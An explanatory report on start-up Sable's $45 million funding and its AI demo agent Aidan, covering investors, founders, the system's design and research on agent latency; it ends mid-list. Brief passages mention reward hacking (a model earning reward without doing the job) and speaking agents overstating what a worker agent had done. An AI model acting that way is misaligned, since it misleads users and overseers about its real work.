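# Sable's $45 million funding and Aidan, its AI agent for live product demos

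## What did Sable announce in July 2026, and who is behind it?

Sable is a San Francisco start-up that makes Aidan, an AI agent that demonstrates business software to potential buyers. An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that can take actions such as clicking through a program as well as produce text or speech. Aidan talks with a buyer while operating the product on a shared screen. On 16 July 2026, Sable announced $45 million in funding led by the venture capital firms Sequoia Capital and 8VC. In its press release, Sable (2026) named two customers that already use Aidan with real buyers: Notion, which makes workspace software for documents and projects, and Decagon, which makes AI agents for customer service. Sable also claimed "large public companies" as customers but did not name them, as the Israeli business site CTech noted in *Sequoia leads $45 million bet on Israeli entrepreneur*.

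Fortune magazine ran the story as an exclusive that morning. Lazarus (2026), in *Meet the AI employee that convinced Sequoia to invest $45 million*, spelled the agent's name "Aiden", but Sable's own spelling is "Aidan", which Sequoia and 8VC also use. Almost all public information about the company traces back to that day's announcements, so it comes from Sable or its investors.

### How companies sell business software

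Business software can cost many thousands of dollars a year, and several people at the buying company may have to approve the purchase, so selling it usually takes a series of conversations. A sales development representative makes first contact or answers an enquiry from the website, then "qualifies" the buyer by asking about needs, budget and timing to judge whether the deal is worth a salesperson's time. Someone then gives a demo, showing the product in use, ideally on a task like the buyer's own. An account executive negotiates the price and contract, which salespeople call closing. Onboarding staff then help the customer set up and learn the product, and months later someone may try to sell them more of it.

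Sable's pitch focuses on the gaps between these stages. Sable describes a buyer who has a qualification call with one person, a demo with another and a closing meeting with a third, explaining the same needs each time and waiting for answers in between. The company has a commercial interest in this account because it sells a remedy, but splitting sales work this way is fairly common.

Sable wants Aidan to take over four human jobs at once, as Lazarus reported:

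- sales development, the work of first contact and qualification;
- the demo specialist's job of walking buyers through the product;
- the work of a solutions engineer (or sales engineer), a technical salesperson who gives demos and also answers detailed questions, such as whether the product will connect to the buyer's existing database;
- customer-success onboarding, which begins once the buyer has signed.

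The two middle jobs overlap, and in many companies one person does both. The list omits the account executive, even though Nim Ravid, Sable's chief executive, described Aidan as dealing with buyers "end-to-end, without a human in the loop". The stages that Sable assigned to Aidan in its release (qualification, demos, onboarding and expansion) also leave out closing. People apparently still negotiate the price and get the signature, including at Sable, which has been looking for a "founding account executive" at $80,000 to $120,000 a year, according to Rocketlist's *Sable*, an entry in a jobs directory.

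### The investors and the $45 million

Start-ups usually raise money by selling new shares in rounds. A seed round comes early and pays a small team to build a first version of the product. A Series A tends to be larger and normally follows once some customers use the product and the founders can argue that more money would bring many more. The lead investor in a round negotiates the share price, which the other investors generally accept, and often joins the board of directors, which votes on matters such as replacing the chief executive or selling the company. No law sets the size of either round, and founders have some freedom to choose the label.

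Sable's two lead investors each took a board seat. Shaun Maguire, a partner at Sequoia, holds one, and Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded the data-analysis company Palantir and later 8VC, holds the other. Sable listed the remaining investors as BoxGroup, SV Angel, the Valor Atreides AI Fund, and Sabrina and Evan Hahn.

Lazarus also listed several angel investors (individuals who invest their own money): Brian Halligan and Dharmesh Shah, who founded the sales and marketing software company HubSpot; Scott Wu, chief executive of Cognition, which makes an AI agent for programming; and Antonio Gracias of the investment firm Valor. It is unclear from the two lists whether Gracias invested personally alongside the Valor Atreides fund or the fund's stake was listed under his name. CTech also mentioned founders of Suno, an AI music company, without naming them.

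Sequoia and 8VC led the funding, and the other funds and the angels must have supplied part of the $45 million. Fortune's headline overstates Sequoia's part by crediting it with the whole amount, while the article attributes the money to Sequoia and 8VC together. Neither lead investor has published its share.

It is also unclear whether the $45 million covers one round or two. Sable announced "a $45 million financing round", but Sequoia Capital wrote in its blog post *Partnering with Sable* that it had led Sable's seed round and co-led its Series A. The $45 million is either the Series A alone, in which case the size of the seed round is unknown, or the total of both rounds.

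The wording of the release favours the first reading, as does the pairing of Sequoia and 8VC as leads, which fits a Series A that Sequoia says it only co-led. The second reading has a recent precedent. Three weeks earlier, Fortune (2026) reported that Sail Research, another start-up backed by Sequoia, was launching with $80 million "in seed and Series A funding", a single figure for two rounds. The company profile at the end of Sable's release also supports the second reading, because it gives $45 million as the sum behind the company and doesn't mention earlier money.

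Job directories don't settle how much Sable has raised in total. Fast AI Jobs' *Sable jobs and careers* (2026) lists $45 million as both the size of the Series A and Sable's total disclosed funding, which would mean that Sable either raised no seed round or didn't disclose its size. The compilers most likely entered the one published figure twice. 8VC, which would know, left the "stage" field empty on its company page, *Sable*. The evidence supports a total of at least $45 million.

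Sable gave no valuation either, so it is hard to tell from the $45 million what the investors think the company is worth. Investors who put in that amount would own a tenth of Sable if it was worth $450 million after the deal, the valuation Fortune reported for Sail Research, and a fifth if it was worth $225 million. Sable also published no revenue figure or count of paying customers. Fast AI Jobs's profile of Sable, last updated on 21 October 2026, still showed the July total and no later round.

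### The founders

Ravid, Leon Chen, Linda He and Itamar Rocha founded Sable after meeting at Harvard University. Sable said that they had collectively done AI research in post-training, reinforcement learning and multimodality. Post-training teaches a language model to follow instructions and do useful work after it has learned from a large amount of text. In reinforcement learning, a model tries things and a reward signal strengthens whatever worked. Multimodal models handle images, sound or video as well as text. The release also lists SpaceX, Google, Meta and Together AI as past employers of "members of the team", but doesn't specify who worked where. Other sources give much more detail about two of the founders.

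As a Harvard student, Linda He co-wrote a paper on post-training during an internship at Together AI, which provides computing and tools for open AI models. *Scaling Instruction-Tuned LLMs to Million-Token Contexts via Hierarchical Synthetic Data Generation* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) addresses a shortage of training questions about very long documents. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window and measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). To make good use of a longer window, a model needs practice on such questions, but hardly any existed because they are slow and expensive for people to write.

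The team had other models write the question-and-answer pairs. The team split each book into sections of 12,000 tokens and then into chunks of 4,000, short enough for an ordinary model to handle well, and had a model summarise the pieces. The model then wrote questions, starting with the whole book and working down to details, along with some whose answers drew on two to four separate chunks. This produced 582,900 question-and-answer pairs from 7,772 books. The team could join several books together to make training examples of any length.

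They trained a small open model, Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, on this material in four stages, extending its context window from 180,000 tokens to a million. On InfiniteBench, a set of tests on texts of more than 100,000 tokens, the original model averaged 51.3, the 180,000-token version 59.5, and the million-token version 54.8. The work isn't about sales, but it bears on a problem Sable also has, because an agent that answers questions about a company's product has to draw on many manuals and recorded calls.

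Rocha appears to be Itamar Rocha Filho, a Brazilian-trained computer engineer whose personal website matches the founder's name, university and employers, though it does not mention Sable. He describes himself there as a second-year master's student at Harvard who works on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks a model's answer, such as a sum or a piece of code, and rewards the model only if the answer is right. One of his projects compares this training with evolution strategies, which make random changes to a model and keep the ones that help. He examines when evolution strategies do as well and when they avoid "reward hacking", where a model earns the reward without doing the job. In *Publications*, he also describes two industry internships involving video and speech, both of which Aidan needs. At Google he ran experiments on a model used in YouTube's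 video compression, and at Meta in London he turned research models for speech into working products.

Ravid was a Harvard senior in economics when the Harvard Gazette profiled him in March 2025 in *Sense of isolation, loss amid Gaza war sparks quest*. He grew up in Tel Aviv, spent a couple of his teenage years in Connecticut, and served four years in the Israeli army before college. Three of his friends died in the Hamas attack on the Nova music festival on 7 October 2023. Afterwards he brought Israeli, Jewish, Muslim and Arab students together for private dinners and discussions, and was one of two student members of Harvard's task force on antisemitism. CTech credits him with founding Survived To Tell, an initiative that shared the stories of survivors and hostages' families with an audience abroad.

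None of this is AI research, though the Gazette had no particular reason to mention any. The technical credentials in Sable's announcement fit Linda He and Rocha much better than they fit the chief executive. Sequoia Capital instead praised Ravid's gift for recruiting able people and getting them to work together. The company and its investors describe Chen only as one of the four. No source says which founder or employee worked at SpaceX.

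### How old and how large the company is

CTech dates the founding to October 2025, nine months before the announcement, but work may have begun earlier. The careers site Rise carried two job advertisements, *Forward Deployed AI Engineer @ Sable*, dated 11 August 2025, and *AI Engineer @ Sable*, dated 29 September. Neither mentions Aidan or the founders, but both describe a San Francisco company that combines voice, video and browser navigation to make "digital-human" workers, so they are very likely from the same Sable. Rocha Filho's website also puts him in the San Francisco area from June to September that year, on a fellowship at AGI House. The founders may have registered the company in October. Even counting from August, Sable was under a year old when it raised the money, as it said.

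In July Sable had around 15 employees, all in the United States, and was starting to recruit engineers in Israel, according to CTech. Sequoia Capital counted ten Harvard alumni among the early hires, along with former quantitative traders and winners of the International Mathematical Olympiad. The day after the announcement, Sable advertised for its first designer (*Founding Designer*, 2026) and for someone to take charge of customer deployments (*Growth*, 2026). That person would plan each deployment with the client, build the sequences that Aidan follows, and find and fix its shortcomings. Each new customer therefore takes up some of a small staff's time, even though Sable calls deployment simple.

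Rocketlist and Built In's *AI Engineer @ Sable* give a much larger headcount of 56 employees. Built In also gives a founding year of 2019, before Ravid started at Harvard. Both figures match BounceWatch's *Sable*, an entry for a different company, a New York financial start-up. FinTech Futures' *New US bank on the block Sable aims to support new migrants* describes the same start-up, which offered bank accounts to recent immigrants. A database almost certainly merged the two companies' records. Rocketlist has the right founding year, 2025, but seems to have kept the wrong headcount.

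By October 2026, Fast AI Jobs listed Sable as having 11 to 50 employees and eight open positions. Some were in New York as well as San Francisco, and one was for an engineer to work on evaluations, which are tests of how well an AI system does its job.

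## What does Aidan do during a customer call?

Sable has published no technical paper about Aidan, and its press release gives the technology only a few paragraphs. The company's job advertisements give more detail, especially *Research Engineer*, which names the main parts of the system and the problems still to work on. But an advertisement is meant to make the work sound exciting, so it could describe something half-built as if it were finished.

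Aidan mainly gives demos to new buyers, but Notion also uses it to help customers set up the product and to train partner firms, according to *Naoma vs Sable* (Zakharov, 2026). Dmitry Zakharov runs Naoma, a rival of Sable, so he has an interest in how Sable comes across, but he has collected more about Aidan than any news outlet.

### Preparing Aidan for a client

Before Aidan can take a call, it needs information about the client's product and how the client sells it. Clients supply recordings of sales calls, documentation and marketing material, and their best salespeople give interviews. Sable turns all this into what it calls the Brain, a "context graph" of the client's knowledge. A graph here is a network of linked items. The entry for a calendar feature, for example, might link to its help page, to a common complaint from buyers, and to a good salesperson's reply on a recorded call.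 Software can then fetch related facts together instead of searching thousands of pages for each answer. Sable hasn't published the Brain's structure.

Each client gets its own Brain, according to The Next Web's *Sable raised $45 million from Sequoia to build an AI*. Lazarus reported that the client can use the same Brain for demos, onboarding and launches in new countries without starting again for each.

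The Brain might contain the fact that a product can produce an overtime report, but Aidan also has to find the report on the screen. Sable's "Skills" store knowledge of how to operate a client's interface, and Sable makes them from screen recordings and demos given by people. Sable wants this knowledge to be "durable", presumably because software companies often move buttons and rename menus. If a Skill stored only the position of each click, the next redesign would break it. A durable Skill would also record the purpose of each step, such as opening the reports page, so that Aidan could look for the button in its new place. This is an inference from the word "durable", and it is also unclear whether Skills are part of the Brain. A near-identical advertisement, Sable's *Applied AI Engineer, Generalist* (2026), doesn't mention Skills, probably because that job is more about running projects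 across several engineers.

Sable's staff and clients also build "journeys". Sable doesn't define the word, but it seems to mean a planned route through the product for a certain kind of buyer. According to the advertisements, Aidan can change the route during the call, so a journey should be looser than a script. Clients have tools for building journeys, editing the Brain, adjusting the agent and studying past sessions. Most users of these tools work in marketing, sales or customer success, according to Sable's *Product Engineer* (2026), so the tools have to make sense to people who don't write code.

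### Voice, hands, eyes and verifiers

Sable says Aidan works across "four modalities" but names five parts: voice, hands, eyes, the Brain and the verifiers. The voice, hands and eyes handle the live exchange with the buyer, and the Brain supplies the facts and selling methods.

The voice part holds a two-way conversation in several languages. Zakharov describes it as full-duplex speech, meaning it listens while it talks, so a buyer can interrupt mid-sentence. Sable promises sessions "in any language" in its release, while Zakharov says the company claims "dozens" and found no exact count. The best public evidence is one anecdote from Sequoia partner Shaun Maguire, who told Lazarus about a demo in which Aidan switched from English to Mandarin and Spanish partway through.

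"Hands" is Sable's name for browser use, in which an AI model operates ordinary web pages by clicking and typing. Such a model usually receives a picture of the page, or the code behind it, and chooses one action. Other software performs the action and returns the changed page, and the cycle repeats until the task is done. Every cycle takes time and can go wrong, which matters more when a buyer is waiting. Sable hasn't said whether Aidan uses pictures, code or both.

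Aidan's "eyes" monitor the screen throughout the call, so it can respond to a change on the page even if the buyer hasn't spoken, whereas an ordinary chatbot waits for a message. Sable wants its engineers to improve how Aidan uses what is on the screen "to decide when and how to intervene". Good human presenters make the same judgement, since a buyer who opens the wrong menu may want help or may just be curious.

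Sable's public descriptions don't make clear which screen Aidan watches. If the buyer and Aidan share a virtual machine, Aidan only needs to see that machine's display. But 8VC says Aidan can see "a user's screen" and help with implementation, the work of getting the product running for a new customer. A customer setting up a real account might share their own screen instead. Aidan might also watch different screens on different kinds of call.

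In AI research, a verifier is a program or a second model that checks whether a model's work is right. Software can easily check some parts of a demo, such as whether the reports page opened after Aidan tried to open it. It is much harder to check whether an explanation suited the buyer, or whether Aidan should have kept quiet for another ten seconds. Sable describes the verifiers only as its way to "keep evaluating Aidan's performance in real scenarios", so they may catch mistakes during a call or only score it afterwards.

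According to Sable's release, Aidan already learns from its calls by finding gaps in its knowledge, recording what worked and refining its answers. The research advertisement makes this look less settled, because the new engineer would study Aidan's calls to find poor actions, work out what would have been better, and find ways for the system to learn from them automatically. Sable also expects whoever runs a client's deployment to fix Aidan's shortcomings the same week, so people make some of the improvements. Aidan may well improve with use, but how much it improves without help from staff is unknown.

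### LiveBox and shared control

Aidan and the buyer meet in a LiveBox, Sable's name for a virtual machine (a simulated computer that runs on a remote server) that both can operate. Lazarus described it as a window on the client's website that looks like a laptop. Unlike in most screen-sharing calls, the buyer can click as well as watch.

Sable's *Platform Engineer* (2026) is the best guide to the machinery. The engineer would look after "provisioning" (preparing machines when calls need them), the streaming of sessions, and the barriers that isolate one environment from another. These duties suggest an arrangement much like an ordinary remote desktop:

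1. When a call begins, Sable's system starts a virtual machine and opens the client's product in a browser there.
2. The system streams a live picture of that browser to the buyer.
3. The buyer's clicks and keystrokes travel back to the virtual machine, which also receives Aidan's.
4. The page changes, and both the buyer's picture and Aidan's view of the page update.

Sable hasn't confirmed these steps, though it would be hard to provide shared control of a remote browser without something similar. This setup also uses Sable's computing power on every call, so the same engineer is responsible for the cost per session. That cost affects Sable's margins because the company charges by usage.

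Two users sharing one mouse pointer can get in each other's way. If Aidan is typing a name into a search box when the buyer opens a different page, the rest of the name could end up in the wrong field. The system could prevent this by briefly locking out one user, or by stopping Aidan whenever the buyer touches the mouse and having it look at the page again before acting. Sable hasn't said which method it uses. Sequoia Capital lists "simultaneous human-agent interaction" among the technical problems a product like Aidan has to solve, alongside fast browser use and real-time vision.

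### An invented call

Suppose Elena, who manages a chain of twelve dental clinics, wants software to schedule her staff. She visits a vendor's website and asks for a demo. A window opens with the product inside, and Aidan greets her and asks what she needs. The window follows Lazarus's description, but the wording of the greeting is a guess, and Sable may still be experimenting with it. In July, Sable wanted its first designer to work out how an AI employee "earns a stranger's trust in the first seconds of a conversation".

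Elena says she has 140 staff and that shift swaps cause the most trouble. Aidan's tasks include qualifying buyers, so it would also ask about her budget and timing, probably using questions that the vendor's best salespeople ask. It then chooses a journey for businesses with several sites and starts building a sample week on the screen. Sable has documented the journeys but hasn't explained how Aidan chooses between them.

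Elena interrupts Aidan's explanation of how to add a shift to ask whether one hygienist can work at two clinics. Full-duplex speech should let Aidan stop talking and listen to her question. Aidan also has to cancel its next click, find the answer in the Brain, and use a Skill to open the page for shared staff. Zakharov's account covers the interruption, and Sable's covers live changes to the journey. The order of the steps is inferred, as is any return to the unfinished explanation.

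**She switches to Spanish.** Elena finds it easier to describe her overtime rules in her first language, and Aidan replies in Spanish. Maguire's anecdote supports this. If the vendor's manuals and menus exist only in English, Aidan would have to explain in Spanish while pointing to English labels. Neither Sable nor Maguire has said how well it does this, or whether it can look up English material to answer a Spanish question, though a system that sells abroad would need to.

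Elena wants the overtime report but clicks on "Billing". According to Lazarus, Aidan can notice a change like this and join in without a prompt. Aidan could take her straight to the report, but that would be annoying if she had wanted to see the prices. It could also wait to see whether she looks lost, or ask her. Asking is probably safest, because she has just been talking about overtime and the billing page has nothing to do with it. Sable's advertisement shows that the company is working on this judgement, but no public source gives the rule Aidan follows.

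**She asks something the Brain can't answer.** Elena's accountant uses a small regional payroll program, and she wants to know whether the scheduling software can send hours to it. The vendor's documents don't mention the program. Aidan should tell her that it doesn't have the answer and that someone will find out. But a language model can instead produce a confident "yes", especially if the documents describe links to several similar programs. Sable says that Aidan identifies "knowledge gaps", so it must have some way to detect missing information. It might do so only when it reviews the call, which would be too late for Elena. Sable hasn't published what Aidan is supposed to tell a buyer when it lacks an answer.

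After the call, the vendor should receive some kind of report, since Sable says that Aidan measures engagement, gathers feedback and draws insights from each conversation. An employee could find the payroll question in the session analytics, get the answer from a colleague and add it to the Brain. Sable has described both tools, but this use of them is an inference. It is also unclear how the answer would reach Elena. *Sable vs 1mind* (Zakharov, 2026), written by Naoma's chief executive, reports that Sable's public materials don't mention booking meetings or connecting to a client's customer database. Sable may offer these functions without advertising them, or the vendor's staff may have to contact Elena themselves.

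Elena comes back a week later to ask about setting up her account. If Aidan works as Sable's release describes, she won't have to repeat herself, because one agent "carries full context" from qualification through to onboarding. Zakharov writes that Sable doesn't claim to remember individual buyers between sessions, only to improve the knowledge it holds for the whole organisation. This seems wrong, since an agent can't carry Elena's context into onboarding without a record of what she said. But he is right that Sable hasn't described a feature for remembering buyers. Aidan would need to recognise her, for example by her email address or account, and store her history.

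### Does deployment really require "no integration"?

Sable says that deploying Aidan "is simple and requires no integration". Integration usually means writing code that connects one company's system to another's. Aidan operates a product through its screen, as a person does, so a client may not need to write any such code. The client still has to give Aidan access to the product and put the window on its website, but these are smaller jobs. The claim is plausible in this narrow sense, at least if the client doesn't want Aidan to update its other systems.

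"Simple" is harder to accept, because the client's material has to be turned into a Brain and Aidan has to perform well before it gives demos to buyers. The Sable employee in charge of each deployment also leads calls with the client's executives and has to show them that Aidan is worth the money. Sable says the Brain takes shape "within weeks of deployment", which is quick for a large company but not immediate.

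Other job advertisements suggest the same. The platform engineer would build tools for a deployment team to set up and run environments "without waiting on anyone", so the team apparently sometimes has to wait for engineers now. The product engineer would talk to customers with that team to find out "where they get stuck". Before the funding news, Sable also advertised for a *Forward Deployed AI Engineer*, a role that usually involves working closely with a client to fit software to its needs. In October Sable was still recruiting a deployment strategist and an engagement lead, according to Fast AI Jobs' *Engagement Lead* (2026).

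Sable wants clients to do more of this themselves, and its job advertisement for a product engineer describes a plan for an easier platform on which customers can create and deploy their own agents. For now, "no integration" probably saves the client's engineers some work but leaves quite a lot for Sable's staff and the client's salespeople.

### Is the product in a LiveBox real or a copy?

Zakharov says that a LiveBox runs "a functional copy of your product", so buyers watch Aidan operate a replica. He contrasts this with Naoma, which he says shows the real product in a live browser session. But Sable says in a job ad for a platform engineer that every session runs on "a real product environment".

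The two descriptions may differ less than they seem to. Software companies often keep several working installations of a product, called environments. Customers use one, and others hold made-up data for testing or demos. A demo environment runs the product's real code, but someone could reasonably call it a copy.

A more literal copy seems unlikely for products like Notion. Notion depends on the company's own servers, and its engineers would have to do a great deal of work to put a full replica inside a virtual machine. That would be hard to reconcile with "no integration". Sable could copy only the appearance of certain screens, but then the buyer couldn't explore the product freely. It would be much easier to open a browser in the virtual machine and log in to a demo account on the real service. This would also fit the advertisements, which describe Aidan's "hands" as browser use "inside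 real products".

The difference matters to both the buyer and the client. A copy might lack the newest features or respond faster than the product the buyer will get. For the client, a copy or a demo account with invented data is safer than a real account, because a wrong click can't delete anyone's work. Zakharov, the same rival, acknowledged in *Sable vs Supersonik* (2026) that a controlled virtual machine makes demos more reliable, but he didn't cite a source for the phrase "functional copy". Sable hasn't settled the matter, though the evidence slightly favours the view that Aidan uses the real software through a demo account.

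### What Sable has not disclosed

The largest gap in Sable's account is that it hasn't named the AI models behind Aidan or said whether it trained any of its own. It credits recent "improvements in vision and computer-use models" together with its own advances, which suggests that it builds at least partly on other companies' models. The choice of models affects how much each call costs, how easily a rival could build the same thing, and how far Aidan depends on suppliers who can change their prices or withdraw a model.

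The release also lists "video" among Aidan's abilities without explanation. It could mean that Aidan has an animated face, and Fortune did print a picture of a cartoon robot next to Ravid. It could also mean that Aidan receives video from the buyer's camera, which would be a much more sensitive feature.

Sable hasn't published figures for response times, failed clicks or wrong answers, or explained how the verifiers score a call. It also hasn't said whether lessons from one client's calls improve the agents that serve other clients. Outsiders can't easily find this out by trying Aidan, because as of August 2026 Zakharov found no free trial, public launch or official product video.

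Sable also hasn't said whether Aidan can bring an employee into a call, what would trigger this, or what happens when nobody is available, such as overnight. A buyer may want a discount, make a complaint or ask to speak to a person.

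## Why is it hard for software to talk, watch and click at the same time?

A good human presenter can hold a conversation while finding the right page and noticing where the buyer is looking. Software can do each of these things, but at very different speeds. People expect a spoken reply within a fraction of a second, while an AI model often takes several seconds to click. Response times from Sable are not available, so research on other systems is the best guide.

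### The loop behind every click

Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025), in *OSWorld-Human*, timed the cycle of looking and acting in two of the leading open-source computer-use agents of 2025. One of them, Agent S2, works like this:

1. The system captures a screenshot.
2. A large AI model reads the screenshot and the history of the task, then plans the next action, such as opening the Reports menu.
3. A smaller vision model turns the plan into a position on the screen.
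4. Ordinary software performs the click or types the text.
5. The large model examines a new screenshot to judge whether the action worked.

The cycle repeats until the agent finishes, gives up or reaches a limit of 50 steps.

The timings came from 39 tasks in OSWorld, a standard set of 369 test tasks in ordinary desktop programs. Planning took 53% of Agent S2's time and checking took 34%, while screenshots and actions took less than 2% each. Late steps could take three times as long as early ones, because the model had to reread a growing history. In one case an agent needed 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs, which should take a person under 30 seconds. Abhyankar and her colleagues also worked out the shortest route through every task by hand and compared 16 agents against it. Even the best took 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as necessary.

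Newer models are much faster. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, Carnegie Mellon University, 2026) tested dozens of agent set-ups on identical virtual machines, using 50 representative OSWorld tasks. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 90.8% on its lowest reasoning setting and took 89.5 seconds per task. It averaged 19.1 actions per task but sent them in 5.9 batches, so it often took several actions after one look at the screen. On the highest reasoning setting, limiting it to one action at a time raised the average time per task from 127 to 183 seconds without changing the score.

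Batching is riskier when a buyer shares control, because one click from her can make the rest of the batch run on the wrong page. Checking the screen after every click is safer but slower.

Looking at the screen too soon can also slow an agent down. OSWorld's standard software waits two seconds after each action so that the program can catch up. Aggarwal and colleagues removed the wait and made other changes, which cut the time from action to screenshot from 2–3 seconds to 28 milliseconds or less. GPT-6 Astra then got slower, averaging 99.0 seconds per task. In one task it opened a "Save As" window, received a screenshot taken before the window appeared, and asked for a new screenshot 5.8 seconds later. A company that shows the same product every day could probably do better by learning how long each page takes to load.

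### Pixels or page structure

A screenshot shows what the buyer sees, but the model has to work out which items are buttons and where to click. An agent can instead read an accessibility tree, a structured list of the items on the screen that programs provide mainly for screen-reading software. The list gives each item's role, name and value, and its place among the others. The code behind a web page offers something similar. With either, an agent can choose the button named "Reports" without estimating its position, and the choice may still work after a designer moves the button.

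The structure can include items that are out of view, so an agent might talk about something the buyer can't see. It may also represent a complicated chart as one unlabelled object. Some agents use a compromise called Set-of-Marks, in which software adds numbered labels to the clickable parts of a screenshot and the model picks a number.

Reading pixels used to be a serious weakness for agents. Abhyankar and colleagues traced 23% of the errors made by GTA1, the other agent they timed, to failures to find the right spot, which could lengthen a task by as many as 30 steps. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of finding where to click, against 76.9% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 completed 86.0% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, an updated version of OSWorld, without an accessibility tree, according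 to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026). Agents can now read pixels well enough to use a wide range of software. Page structure is still attractive for a demo of one familiar web product, because a button's name identifies it more exactly than its position does.

### How software takes turns in a conversation

The traditional voice assistant is a chain of three programs. One turns speech into text, a language model writes a reply, and a third turns the reply into speech. *NemotronLabs VoiceChat* (2026) explains that most such systems are half-duplex and start to prepare an answer only after a detector finds that the user has stopped speaking.

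People don't wait for silence in this way. *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language* (Levinson and Torreira, 2015) puts the typical gap between speakers at about 200 milliseconds, although a person needs more than 600 milliseconds to prepare one word. Listeners must therefore predict the end of a sentence and plan their reply while the other person is still talking. Estimates of the gap vary. *Timing in Conversation* (Meyer, 2023) gives a median that is often below 300 milliseconds, and a survey of 24 languages cited in *Human turn-taking development* found an average of 59 milliseconds.

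People also read meaning into a late answer. Levinson and Torreira report that in recorded conversations, gaps of 700 milliseconds or more tend to come before unwelcome replies, such as refusals. If a buyer asks whether the product can handle two clinics and Aidan takes two seconds to say yes, the yes may sound doubtful, though buyers may make allowances for software.

Software that replies faster usually interrupts more. *D2* (2026) tested a speech model that processes sound in slices. With 80-millisecond slices, the model answered 0.52 seconds after the speaker finished, but it stayed quiet through only 21% of speakers' mid-sentence pauses. With 1,040-millisecond slices, it took 1.38 seconds to answer and stayed quiet through 62% of those pauses. Neither setting would suit a demo in which a buyer stops to think about her overtime rules.

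A full-duplex system keeps listening while it speaks, so it has to interpret each new sound. Full-Duplex-Bench, a common test of this ability, uses 353 pauses, 119 finished turns, 200 interruptions and 55 points where a listener might say "mm-hm", according to *An LLM Is All You Need* (2026). A later version adds background voices and users who turn to talk to somebody else, as is likely when two colleagues share a room on a sales call. *M3-DuplexBench* (2026) rewards a system for stopping quickly when the user interrupts, but for continuing to talk when the user only murmurs agreement.

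Some systems use the meaning of the words as well as the sound. *HiThink Turn* (2026) describes a control module that decides when an assistant should speak or yield. In one test, letting the module react as soon as it recognised an interruption, without waiting for the full request, raised the success rate from 89% to 98% and cut the average decision time from 3.38 to 1.32 seconds. In ordinary turn-taking, the whole system responded in 0.625 seconds. The system is a chain of separate programs, so full-duplex conversation doesn't require a single model.

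Voice agents have more trouble when they must do something before they can answer. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested six systems on 100 recordings of real people making requests, with hesitations and changes of mind. To succeed, a system had to call the right software functions, such as a flight search, with the right details. The best system, OpenAI's GPT-Realtime, succeeded in 60% of cases and the worst in 41%. Average times to a useful answer ranged from 4.25 to 10.12 seconds, even though the functions returned their results instantly. The traditional chain was slowest, taking 8.78 seconds to say its first word.

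The systems had particular trouble when a speaker asked for one thing and corrected it mid-sentence, as a buyer might by saying "show me March, no, April." GPT-Realtime succeeded in 59% of these cases and the chain in 18%.

*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) measured how much ability a system loses when it works through speech instead of text. A text model completed 85% of 278 tasks. Full-duplex voice agents completed 31% to 51% with clean audio, and 26% to 38% with background noise and varied accents. The text model had time to reason, so speech alone may not explain the whole gap. Both studies date from spring 2026, and newer voice models may do better.

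### Adding up the delay

Take Elena, the clinic manager in the invented call, who asks for an overtime report that is three clicks away. Aggarwal and colleagues measured 89.5 seconds for an average of 19.1 actions, of which 12.7 seconds went on performing the actions and returning screenshots. That leaves about 4.0 seconds per action for the model and 0.7 for the machinery. Adding the response time from *HiThink Turn* gives this estimate:

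| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Notice that Elena has finished and start to respond | 0.6 seconds |
| Choose and check three actions | 12.1 seconds |
| Perform them and capture the results | 2.0 seconds |
| Total | 14.7 seconds |

The total is over 70 times the usual gap between human speakers. The figure is rough because it applies averages from unfamiliar desktop tasks to a product Aidan would know well. It also assumes the agent sometimes takes several actions between looks at the screen, so an agent that looked after every click would probably take longer.

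Faster models would shorten the delay. OpenAI sells a mode that runs GPT-6 Astra at up to twice the normal speed for twice the price, which would bring the total down to about 9 seconds. Storing the three clicks that open the report would help more, because a large model wouldn't have to choose them, and the delay would fall to roughly 2.6 seconds. This time saving is probably the main practical value of something like Sable's Skills.

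### Talking while the clicks happen

Another way to hide the delay is to split the work between two models. A fast one handles the conversation while a slower one plans and clicks. Aidan could then tell Elena that the report breaks overtime down by clinic, and ask which month she wants, while the slower model goes through the menus. Sable hasn't said whether Aidan works this way.

*Just A Rather Very Intelligent Spoken Agent* (Chen and Chen, 2026) describes a system of this kind built at the chip company NVIDIA. A speaking agent followed the written log of a slower "worker" agent and answered questions about it. Across 34 long tasks, spoken replies began 0.69 to 2.89 seconds after the question, depending on which model the speaking agent used.

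Filling time with empty talk works less well. In the tests by Lin and colleagues, the voice model Ultravox began 88% of its answers with a filler phrase, such as a promise to check. It talked over the user in 48% of cases and still took 8.4 seconds to give the answer, partly because it spoke before it called any function. xAI's Grok often called a function silently before the user had finished speaking, and it interrupted about half as often. It seems better to start the work early than to start talking early. In a demo, though, the buyer would see an early click, and Aidan might have to undo it if she changed her mind.

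The two models can also get out of sync. The speech model may describe a chart that hasn't loaded, or continue its explanation after a click has failed. Chen and Chen found that some speaking models overstated what the worker had done, even when given its log. Another AI model gave between 70% and 94% of the answers about progress at least four out of five for matching the log.

*VoCa* (2026) describes a partial remedy, a voice assistant that talks while drawing on a shared canvas and ties each drawing action to a stretch of speech. The assistant can open with a sentence that needs no picture, then match later sentences to what appears. In a product demo, the system would also have to confirm that the page had loaded before talking about it, and drop both the sentence and the click if the buyer interrupted. Joining the parts can also weaken the conversation. When *Context Spanning* (2026)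 connected a full-duplex speech model to a separate language model, the combined system replied quickly but handled pauses, interruptions and connected turns less well.

An agent that watches must also decide when to speak without being asked. Chen and Chen tested a simpler case, in which the speaking agent looked for signs that the worker was stuck and asked a simulated expert for advice. With 18 such interventions, the score of a worker based on Claude Opus 4.7 rose from 64% to 76%. Weaker speaking models sometimes stepped in needlessly or at a bad moment. Aidan's job is harder because a buyer leaves no written log of her thoughts.

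### Forty clicks in a row

Small error rates add up over a long demo. If each click succeeds with probability *p*, and one failure doesn't affect the next click, then the chance that all *n* clicks succeed is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *pⁿ*. For 40 clicks:

- at 99% accuracy per click, 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.67, so about one demo in three contains a mistake;
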